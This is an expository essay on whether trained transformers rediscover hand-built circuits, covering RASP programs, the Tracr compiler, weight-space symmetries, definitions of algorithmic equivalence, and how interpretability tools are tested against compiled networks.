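# Do Trained Neural Networks Rediscover Hand-Built Circuits? Comparing Learned and Engineered Mechanisms

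## Background: trained networks, hand-built networks and the language that connects them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps, and what it computes depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Nearly every network in use today gets its weights from training, in which a computer starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A person can also work out the weights, which is how the field began. McCulloch and Pitts wrote every connection of their small networks by hand to compute logical functions, as Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*.

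Someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows how it gets its answers. Mehta and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, write small networks for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and did not allow any training. In each of 26 runs, the agent's network answered all 2,000 fresh test questions correctly. The network for the greatest common divisor uses a version of Euclid's method, repeatedly replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). For example, 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, then 4 and 0, so the answer is 4. The network does this with a block of three hidden units, repeated 1,000 times.

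Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that nobody programs a language model directly and that the strategies it learns in training are opaque even to its developers. When the company's researchers examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that one path of computation estimated the sum roughly, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. They did not find the school method of carrying the 1.

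A trained network and a hand-built one can give the same answers but compute them differently. A network is hand-built if its weights come from analysis or from a compiler (software that turns a written program into weights) rather than from data. Comparisons with a trained network use the hand-built network, or the program it was compiled from, as the reference.

### What a transformer computes

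Much of the research on this comparison is about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and produces an output at each position, often a score for each possible next token.

The network first replaces each token with a vector, the token embedding, which depends only on the token's identity. A second vector, the position embedding, depends only on the token's position in the sequence. GPT-2-style models add the two vectors, while many newer models encode position differently.

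The sum is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position has one such vector, which runs through the whole network. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and a quantity that an early layer wrote stays available until a later layer cancels it.

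Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. To decide how much position i should take from position j, the head computes a score,

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where d is the length of the key vectors. It then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one, by a formula known as softmax:

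a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₘ exp s(i, m).

The head's output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j), which is passed through a final linear map and added to the residual stream at that position. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what that information is. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two choices are entirely separable.

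The other kind of layer, the feed-forward layer or MLP, works on one position at a time and applies the same function at each. In its simplest form it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative entry of the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. No information crosses between positions. What the layer lacks in reach it makes up in flexibility, because with enough hidden units it can approximate practically any function of the vector it receives. After the final layer one more matrix turns the residual stream into output scores. (Working transformers also rescale the vectors before each layer. Elhage and colleagues set this step, layer normalization, aside for simplicity.)

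### What gradient descent settles and what it leaves open

All the matrices above contain weights, and gradient descent is the standard way to set them from data. The researcher first picks a loss, a number L(θ) that measures how badly the network does when its weights are θ. Usually it is an average, over the training examples, of a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the right answer. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The computer moves the weights a small step the other way,

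θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

with η a small step size, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same output on every training example have exactly the same loss, even if they compute that output differently. Some of these differences are deep, but others are trivial. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change the network's behaviour.

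Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal representations. They started with a small network, produced by an open-ended evolutionary search, that draws a skull by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. They then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. Because the inputs are points on a grid, they could also display the activity of each hidden unit as a picture. Units in the evolved network tended to correspond to whole, separable features of the image, while in the trained network the same information was split into scattered, redundant fragments. This is a position paper about a toy domain, so it does not establish how common such fragments are in large models.

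Testing on fresh data rules out fewer predictors than one might hope. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out data. The paper is mainly concerned with predictors that behave differently once the data change. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input but compute it by different methods are a harder case, since no amount of test data can distinguish them.

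The outcome is still not arbitrary, because each gradient depends on the current weights, so the starting values, the architecture and the details of the optimizer can all push training towards some methods and away from others. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes experiments on pairs of networks trained with identical random seeds and data order. Without interference, the two networks came out exactly the same. After a small perturbation to one of them, their training trajectories diverged, yet they ended at nearly the same loss. The loss therefore does not determine which method a network learns, and only experiments can show whether the training procedure does.

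### RASP: a transformer's operations as a programming language

An engineer's solution is hard to compare with anything while it exists only as a table of weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a better notation, a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program works only with sequences as long as the input and with square tables that have one row and one column per position. It starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), which stand for the token and position embeddings. It builds everything else with three operations.

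An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately and corresponds to the feed-forward layer. On the two-letter input "hi", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2].

Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "less than". It compares every key with every query and records the results in a table of trues and falses, with a row for each query and a column for each key. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "less than", an entry is true when the key is less than the query. The first row is therefore true only in the first column, the second row in the first two, and the third row in all three. The table, called a selector, represents an attention head's pattern of weights.

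Aggregate corresponds to the averaging step of the head. It takes a selector and a sequence of values, and for each row it averages the values in the selected columns. For the selector just described and the values [10, 20, 30], it returns [10, 15, 20].

RASP is deliberately restrictive. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Information can move between positions only through a select and an aggregate. Weiss and colleagues could therefore determine from a program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it, but not the weights, which a later compiler, Tracr, supplies. RASP's version of attention is also more limited than a real transformer's. A selector either chooses a position or excludes it, and weights all chosen positions equally, whereas a softmax can spread its weight in any proportions. Later authors have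 defined several dialects of RASP, some to remove limits like this one.

### A worked example: the fraction of "x"

A program from Weiss and colleagues computes, at each position of a string, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". "So far" includes the current token. In slightly simplified notation it has three lines:

```
is_x       = indicator(tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
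frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the string "xacx", the first line works elementwise and marks each "x" with a 1, which gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second line builds a selector in which each position selects itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. In the table below, each row is a query position and 1 means "selected".

| Query | x (0) | a (1) | c (2) | x (3) | Average of `is_x` |
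|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| a (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| c (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 |
| x (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2 |

The output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

A transformer can follow the same steps. A feed-forward layer writes `is_x` into an unused direction of the residual stream, and an attention head in the next layer reads it. For the head to behave like the selector, its scores must be equal on the selected positions and far lower elsewhere. Suppose the third row's scores are 0, 0, 0 and −100. Softmax then gives the first three positions a weight of 1/3 each and the fourth less than 10⁻⁴³, so the head's output is effectively 1/3.

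An engineer could also have marked the tokens that are *not* "x", averaged those marks to get [0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2], and subtracted the result from 1. If the token embedding already has a coordinate that equals 1 for "x" and 0 otherwise, the engineer could have skipped the feed-forward step and had the head average that coordinate directly. All three versions give the same output on every string, so they have the same loss. Gradient descent might end at any of them, or at some patchwork that no engineer would write and that gives correct fractions only up to the length of the longest training string.

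### Does training arrive at the engineer's solution, and how could anyone tell?

Early evidence on both halves of the question comes from Weiss and colleagues, who wrote RASP programs for tasks such as reversing a string, then trained transformers of the size each program calls for and looked at their attention patterns. Their reversal program first computes the length of the string, using a head that attends evenly to every position, and then has each position select the one at the opposite end. The best trained transformer reversed strings with 99.99% accuracy. Its second-layer head matched the program's selector, but its first-layer head favoured the last position instead of attending evenly. This is plausibly another way to compute the length, since the length can be worked out from the index of the last token.

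Weiss and colleagues judged the match by eye, from attention maps on sample inputs. An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is or what later layers do with it, so very different computations could produce the same map.

In another experiment, they added a term to the loss that penalized attention patterns that differed from the program's. On three of the harder tasks, the networks then reached about 99% accuracy or better, with patterns that resembled the program's. This result bears on the distinction between expressible and learnable functions, which recurs throughout the subject. A function is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if a stated training procedure reliably reaches such a setting. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) makes the same distinction,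 between expressivity and trainability. A hand-built network proves that a function is expressible but not that it is learnable. The experiment showed that gradient descent can reach weights that produce attention patterns like the program's when the loss includes this penalty, but not that it does so without the penalty.

The answer matters to theorists, who use hand-built solutions to predict what trained networks will do. Weiss and colleagues tried this with a task they call double-histogram, which is to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. Their program needs two layers with two heads each. Trained transformers of that size averaged 99.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.5% with one layer removed, and doubling the heads in the remaining layer raised it only to 83.5%. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, made a similar prediction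 using C-RASP, a dialect built around counting. They proved that deeper programs can do more than shallower ones. They also found that, on one family of tasks, the theory predicts the depth at which trained transformers begin to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on.

Successes like these are suggestive, but a theory can correctly predict size or accuracy even if the trained network does not run the theorist's program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorems show transformers *can* carry out RASP-like computations, but not that trained ones do. The predictions also sometimes fail. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) rates the C-RASP framework as the most predictive theory of its kind, and also discusses a family of parity tasks on which the theory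 predicts success at longer lengths but trained transformers fail.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its internals, have a different use for hand-built networks. They usually have no known correct answer against which to check a tool's explanation of a trained network, so they test the tool on a hand-built network, whose mechanism is already known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr* largely for this purpose, and test collections have followed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one with 121 RASP programs generated by GPT-4 and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

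The value of such a test depends on how closely trained networks resemble hand-built ones, and the two can look very different. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a network for the video game Breakout whose weights the language model GPT-6 Astra had written directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, and the largest was 1,000. A network trained by reinforcement learning used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. A tool could work on the first kind of network because its weights are so tidy, then fail on the second. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not as proof that it works on trained ones.

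## What it means for two networks to use the same mechanism

The claim that a trained network uses the same mechanism as a hand-built one can mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Same behaviour: the two networks give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs.
- Same algorithm: they also compute the same intermediate quantities, each from the same earlier ones, at a stated level of detail.
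- Same encoding: they also store those quantities in the same form, for example as a single number or as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for one 1, whose position gives the value).
- Same weights up to symmetry: their weights are also equal, apart from changes that cannot affect the network's function, such as listing the hidden units in a different order.

### One task, four comparisons

A task from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, is simple enough to separate all four. A network receives n numbers, each between 1 and n, and decides whether every number from 1 to n appears exactly once. This is true exactly when no number repeats, so the network has to detect duplicates. It could sort the list and look for equal neighbours. Sorting [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3, 3], which has two 3s side by side. The network could instead count how often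 each number occurs and look for a count above 1. The same list has one 1, no 2s and two 3s.

If both networks work perfectly, they produce the same output on every such list, but they use different algorithms. One computes a sorted list along the way, while the other computes tallies.

A claim that two networks use the same mechanism has to specify the set of inputs. One of Sun and Toneva's programs detects duplicates by sorting the list and then checking whether odd and even numbers alternate. This works for n numbers between 1 and n, because a sorted list that alternates must rise at every step, and only 1, 2, …, n does that within the range. It fails on lists with larger numbers such as [1, 3, 5], which has no duplicates but does not alternate. A tally would give the right answer for this list.

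Two networks that both tally can run the same algorithm with different encodings. For the two 3s in [3, 1, 3], one might store the number 2 in a single coordinate, while the other might have a coordinate for each possible tally from 0 to 3 and store (0, 0, 1, 0). Comparing encodings also requires a rule for which differences count, since rotating one-hot vectors changes their coordinates but preserves their information and geometric arrangement. One reasonable rule treats two encodings as the same if a linear map converts each into the other. Under this rule, the two tally encodings are different. Multiplying the one-hot coordinates by 0, 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results gives the number, but no linear map goes the other way, because the numbers 0 to 3 lie on a straight line and the four one-hot vectors do not.

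Sun and Toneva used a measure of this kind to compare algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs for lists of ten numbers, four that sort and two that count. For each program, they made 100 networks of different sizes, trained to keep the program's mechanism. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. To compare two programs, they repeatedly checked whether two networks for the same program had more similar activations than two networks for different programs. A score of 1 means that the programs cannot be told apart by their activations, and 0 means that networks for the same program are always closer. The average was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score separated the two methods. Sun and Toneva sampled many networks per program because the score compares encodings, and two networks that run the same algorithm could still store its quantities differently.

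Two networks can also share an encoding and differ in their weights. Suppose both hold a tally c as a single number and write a flag to the same coordinate, 1 for a duplicate and 0 otherwise. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 when it is not. One feed-forward layer could compute

ReLU(c − 1) − ReLU(c − 2)

and the other

2 ReLU(c − 1) − 2 ReLU(c − 1.5).

Both layers give 0 when c is 0 or 1, and 1 for every whole number from 2 up. At c = 1.5, which never occurs, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 1. A change that preserves a layer's function keeps its value the same at every point, so no such change can turn one layer into the other.

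Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. Their activations matched after a rotation, but their weights did not, even after a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations. The proposed explanation is that each attention or feed-forward component has several weight settings that produce the same outputs.

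### Changes to the weights that leave the function intact

Anyone who compares weights has to ignore differences that don't affect the function the network computes. In the first formula above, an engineer could swap the two hidden units, which gives −ReLU(c − 2) + ReLU(c − 1). The engineer could also double the weights going into one unit and halve the weight coming out, which gives ½ ReLU(2c − 2) − ReLU(c − 2). Neither change affects the output for any c, whole or fractional.

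Transformers have many more such symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives equations for most of them, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds the shift of the keys. In the table, W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, W_O is its output matrix, and M is any invertible matrix.

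| Change | Why the function survives |
|---|---|
| Reorder the hidden units of a feed-forward layer | The layer sums over its units, in any order |
| Multiply the weights and bias into a ReLU unit by a positive number, and divide the weights out of it by the same number | ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z) for positive a, so the factors cancel |
| Rotate the residual stream | Every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates to compensate |
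| Replace W_Q by W_Q M, and W_K by W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ | Attention scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where M cancels |
| Replace W_V by W_V M, and W_O by M⁻¹ W_O | The head's output depends only on W_V W_O |
| Reorder the heads in a layer | The layer adds up their outputs |
| Add the same vector to every key | All of a query's scores shift equally, which softmax ignores |

The exact list depends on the architecture. Rescaling works for ReLU but not for GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use instead. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allows only reordering for GELU layers. The rotation survives RMSNorm, a common normalization step that divides a vector by its overall size, because RMSNorm commutes with rotations, as *ARO* (2026) notes. But Li and Shen point out that some position encodings restrict which matrices M are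 allowed.

There are also accidental symmetries, which depend on the particular weights. For example, if two hidden units are identical, dividing their total outgoing weights differently between them doesn't change the network's output.

Researchers can't learn much from comparing one network's query matrix with another's. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product W_V W_O can be identified from a head's output, not the individual factors. The numbering of hidden units is just as arbitrary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that a list of "knowledge neurons" reported by index means nothing in another network until someone has matched up the units.

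Theus and colleagues took independently trained GPT-2 models and image-recognition transformers, and searched for symmetries that brought two networks' weights as close together as possible. They then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured the loss along the way. The loss can rise sharply in the middle with reordering alone, but with the richer symmetries it stayed low, and in some cases did not rise at all. Li and Shen later found almost no rise for language models with 160 million parameters, and only a small one for models with billions.

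If two networks have the same weights up to symmetry, the right alignment puts them at the same point in weight space, so the loss cannot rise between them. But the loss can also stay low between two different points, so a flat path does not prove that the weights are the same. It is even weaker evidence that either network matches something an engineer wrote.

### How much detail belongs to the algorithm

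For the question of rediscovery, the most important sense of "same mechanism" is "same algorithm", which is also the hardest to define. Cognitive scientists faced this problem when they tried to decide which program, if any, describes human thinking. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller explains a distinction associated with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states, and the steps between them, also correspond one to one.

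Buller's example comes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be computing

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

or it might be computing the same product and then adding 2n − n. No input will ever separate these rules, but a machine that follows the second goes through different states. Flanagan was willing to accept either rule as an explanation of the computer. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about what happens between input and output, and that only evidence about the intermediate states can decide between them.

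The simpler of two possible mechanisms may not be the one a system uses. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, people memorized a few digits and then judged whether a given digit was among them. The time they took did not depend on where in the list the digit was, which suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding it. An engineer would have designed the search to stop once it found the digit. Likewise, an engineer's preference for a short, elegant program does not make it more likely that a trained network learned that program.

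Strong equivalence is only as clear as the notion of a state, which depends on how finely one describes the procedure. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The modern version uses division. Given 12 and 8, it divides 12 by 8, which leaves 4, then divides 8 by 4, which leaves 0, so the answer is 4. Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, as does the hand-built network described earlier. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, but the subtraction version takes several steps to do what division does in one, and a child who has not learned to divide can carry it out.

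The difference can disappear in a lower-level description. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. If it represents numbers as rows of strokes, its natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the two versions become the same program.

Sorting and counting can converge in the same way. A standard way to sort in RASP is to count, for each element, how many others are smaller, and move it to the position with that number (ties go by original position). One of Sun and Toneva's counting programs also replaces each element with the number of smaller ones, which turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 0, 1], and then checks for two equal results. The programs use different algorithms if they are described only as "sort" and "count", but a more detailed description shows that they begin with almost the same step.

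Even one person's judgments about which algorithms are the same can fail to form an equivalence relation, as Blass and colleagues show with quicksort. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, splits the list into smaller and larger elements, and repeats on each part. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot, which seems a minor variation, as does going from three to five. But if the sample keeps growing until it is the entire list, finding the first pivot is nearly as hard as sorting, and it would be odd to call the result ordinary quicksort. Each version seems the same as the next, but the first and last seem different, which an equivalence relation does not allow because it must be transitive.

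The natural reply is that nobody needs a relation for all purposes. Blass and colleagues come close to saying this, since they expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to suit some purpose more than others. Two programs that differ only in how much memory they use may count as the same on a large computer but different on a phone. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes a range of relations, from one under which no two programs are the same to one under which all programs that compute the same function are. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) offers one relation as a reasonable approximation for a narrow class of programs. Under this relation, equivalent programs always compute the same function in the same number of steps, but programs that do so are not always equivalent.

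This reply seems good enough for networks, provided that researchers state the relation. Sun and Toneva describe the two extremes of detail. If the description has a single variable between input and output, every network with the right behaviour counts as running the algorithm. If each neuron is a variable, hardly any two networks will match. The useful level of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher predicting whether a duplicate detector will work on larger numbers needs to know whether it tallies or checks for alternating parity, but may not need to know how it encodes the tallies. A researcher who wants to change a tally by editing an activation does need to know the encoding.

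### From perfect accuracy to a mechanism

Training a transformer to 100% accuracy on a task does not show that it learned a particular hand-built construction, even if a researcher has proved that a transformer with the construction's weights performs the task.

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, draws this conclusion explicitly. The paper proves that for any Turing machine, some choice of weights makes a transformer simulate it. Coppola then trained small transformers (two layers, about 4,000 parameters) on five machines. One adds 1 to a binary number, one subtracts 1, one flips every bit, and the other two shift the bits left or right. The transformers started from random weights and were trained to predict a single step of the machine. They reached 100% validation accuracy on all five machines in four epochs (passes through the training data). Coppola writes that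 the construction "is what gradient descent finds given a clean training signal".

The experiment measured the accuracy of outputs on single steps. It supports the claim that the trained networks behave like the construction on the validation inputs, and it shows that these tasks are learnable with this training procedure. Accuracy alone does not establish that the networks use the construction's algorithm, let alone its encoding or weights, because other mechanisms could produce the same outputs. One step of a Turing machine depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, so a short table of rules determines the result, and a network could store that table in many ways.

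Buller proposes that evidence bears on a choice between theories only if it favours one over another. Any correct construction achieves 100% accuracy, whatever its method, so perfect accuracy alone doesn't show which method a network uses.

A second experiment in the same paper, on belief propagation, has a better argument behind it. Belief propagation computes probabilities for linked yes-or-no variables by passing messages between neighbours. Coppola trained a transformer on 18,000 small random examples and tested it on 2,000 others, with an average error of 0.00075. The paper also contains a computer-checked uniqueness theorem, which states that if a transformer with sigmoid units (which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1) computes the exact probabilities for all inputs, it must have the constructed weights. The argument from accuracy requires a theorem like this to rule out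 the alternatives.

But the theorem does not cover the trained network, whose outputs are only nearly exact. In the examples Coppola lists, the largest error is about 0.002. Ruling out other mechanisms would take a further theorem showing that nearly exact outputs require nearly the constructed weights. The two networks do not even have the same shape, since the construction uses 8 coordinates per token and the trained network uses 32.

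According to the paper's most general theorem, every sigmoid transformer, even one with random weights, performs a weighted form of belief propagation on a graph that its weights define. At that level of description, a network already runs belief propagation before training, so finding it afterwards reveals nothing about what training did.

Researchers can still use behaviour to rule out candidate mechanisms by testing inputs on which the candidates disagree. For example, a duplicate detector that passes [1, 3, 5] is not running the alternating-parity program. If the candidates agree on every input, researchers need evidence from inside the network, such as the results of interchange interventions, which copy an internal activation from one run into another.

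### References written before and after inspection

The meaning of a match in such a test depends on when the researcher wrote the reference. A reference written before anyone had looked inside the trained network is a prediction that could have failed. The RASP program for reversing a string was a reference of this kind, and the trained network matched its second attention head but not its first. Only a reference written in advance can show rediscovery, meaning that training independently arrived at a solution an engineer had already worked out.

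Researchers often take a trained network apart first, work out what it does, and then write a program or set weights by hand to do the same. The "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition entered the literature this way. A match between the hand-built version and the original network doesn't show rediscovery in these cases, because the engineer copied the solution from the network. It can still be good evidence that the explanation is correct. If someone built a network from Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and it made the same mistakes as Claude, that would be a reason to believe the account.

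A mechanism found in one network can also recur in networks of other sizes from the same family. Sun and Toneva examined language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had reverse-engineered the parts responsible and reported that two sizes of GPT-2 share one mechanism, while models of the Pythia family share a different one. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results are evidence that mechanisms recur, but not that networks rediscover engineered ones, because no engineer had proposed either mechanism in advance.

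Sun and Toneva also distinguish top-down methods, which start from candidate algorithms and try to align them with a network, from bottom-up methods, which first isolate the relevant parts of the network and then interpret them. Top-down studies are more likely to use a reference written in advance, but they do not always do so, because researchers may take their candidates from earlier studies of similar networks.

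Writing the program first is also not enough if the researcher chooses afterwards how much detail to compare. A program that detects duplicates by sorting does not match a network that detects them by tallying, as long as the comparison includes the sorted list. If the researcher compares only the final answers, the program matches every network that detects duplicates correctly.

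## Compiling a program into a transformer, and what gradient descent changes in it

People who compile a program into a transformer already know what algorithm it runs. Much of what is in the weights has little to do with that algorithm, because a RASP program leaves many details open and the compiler has to set them. A trained network can run the same program with those details set differently. Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, is a good example for separating the details the program specifies from those the compiler sets.

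### From a sorting program to weights

One of their worked examples, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. With two of its variables renamed, it reads:

```
lower      = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(lower)
mover      = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
sort       = aggregate(mover, tokens)
```

In the first line, each number selects the numbers smaller than itself. The operation `selector_width` counts how many it selected, and this count is also the place where the number belongs, if places start at 0. In the last two lines, each place selects the number that belongs there and copies it. For the list [3, 1, 2], the target positions are [2, 0, 1] and the output is [1, 2, 3]. (The paper's own listing has `<=` in the first line, which would send every number one place too far. The program library that DeepMind (2022) released has `<`.)

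Tracr converts the program to weights in six steps, without gradient descent. It first represents the program as a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` as inputs, `sort` as the output, and an arrow from each quantity to whatever the program computes from it.

Second, it lists the values that each quantity could take, which is possible because the user must specify the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. The list may include values that can't occur. In the version that Lindner and colleagues display, for the numbers 1 to 5, `target_pos` has six possible values, although a list of distinct numbers from that range has at most five places.

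In the third step, Tracr translates each node of the graph separately into a feed-forward block or an attention head, using a library of hand-engineered blocks. The `selector_width` operation needs both.

The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Finding the smallest network is a hard optimization problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb based on the longest chain of computations leading to each block. The result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than it needs. For `sort_unique`, the first attention layer and the first feed-forward layer compute the target positions, and the second attention layer moves the numbers. The second feed-forward layer does nothing and is there only because Tracr's layers come in pairs.

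Fifth, Tracr gives each quantity its own separate block of coordinates in the residual stream. The sorting network for the numbers 1 to 5 has 25 coordinates: seven for tokens (including two special markers), five for positions, six for target positions, five for the sorted output, one for an intermediate result and one that always equals 1.

Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every coordinate has a label such as `target_pos:2`. The sixth step turns this into ordinary weight matrices. In Craft, each head has one matrix for the scores and one for the values, and Tracr now factors these into W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Only the products affect the output, so the choice of factors is arbitrary.

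### Sorting three numbers by hand

The list [3, 1, 2] shows what the weights do. The first head has to give a high score to every pair in which the key is smaller than the query. Since each token is a one-hot vector, the head can look the answer up in a table:

| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by a one-hot query on one side and a one-hot key on the other picks out a single entry. Tracr then multiplies all the scores by 100, so softmax gives almost exactly equal weight to the selected positions and almost none to the rest.

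The row for query 1 selects nothing, because no key is smaller than 1. Softmax weights always sum to one, so softmax would treat this empty row as if everything were selected, according to DeepMind's documentation. Tracr therefore requires every input to start with an extra beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which a head can attend to when no other token is selected.

The BOS token also makes counting possible. For each number, the first head selects the BOS token and any smaller numbers, then averages a value that is 1 at the BOS token and 0 everywhere else. If there are w smaller numbers, the average is x = 1/(1 + w), and the feed-forward layer recovers w as 1/x − 1.

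| Number | Selected positions | Head's output x | Target position 1/x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | BOS, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | BOS | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | BOS, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first half of the feed-forward layer finds the bucket that x falls into (around 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), and the second half writes out the matching one-hot vector. The layer doesn't perform a division, because the second step already listed the possible values.

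In the second attention layer, the queries are places and the keys are target positions. For place 0, the number 1 scores 100 because its target position is 0, while 3 and 2 score 0. The BOS token scores 50, so it gets most of the attention when no other token is selected, but its weight in this case is only about 2 × 10⁻²². The head therefore copies the one-hot vector for 1 into place 0. Places 1 and 2 receive 2 and 3 in the same way.

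The program fails when the list contains duplicates. In [3, 1, 3], both 3s have one smaller number, so both are assigned place 1 and nothing is assigned place 2. The original sorting program by Weiss and colleagues breaks ties inside the selector, which picks keys that are smaller, or equal and earlier in the list. Tracr can't compile that selector because it combines comparisons of two pairs of sequences, and a head compares only one query vector with one key vector. Adding the two score tables doesn't solve this, because the sum is 2 where both comparisons hold and 1 where only one does. After the multiplication by 100, a head meant to compute "or" would give the 1s almost no attention whenever there was a 2.

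DeepMind's library avoids ties by adding a small multiple of the position to each number before sorting. With a maximum length of three, [3, 1, 3] becomes [3, 1⅓, 3⅔]. The program needs this step only because of a limit of the compiler, so there is no particular reason to expect it in a trained network that sorts lists with duplicates.

### What the program dictates and what the compiler chose

The program requires the network to compare the numbers with each other, compute a target position for each, and move each number to that position, but it specifies very little about the form these steps take.

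| Feature of a Tracr network | Where it comes from | What a trained network might do |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable keeps its own orthogonal subspace through every layer | Compiler | Reuse or overlap directions |
| Variables are one-hot vectors by default | Compiler | Store a single number, or something else |
| Attention is almost exactly all-or-nothing | RASP's true/false selectors and the compiler's factor of 100 | Spread attention unevenly |
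| No layer normalization | Compiler | Rescale the vectors before each layer |
| Each feature lies along a coordinate axis | Compiler | Use any rotation of those axes |

A trained network could lack every feature in the first column and still run the program. The last row is the clearest case, since rotating the residual stream is one of the symmetries described earlier. Lindner and colleagues suggest applying such a rotation deliberately when an experimenter wants to hide the tidy coordinates from an interpretability tool.

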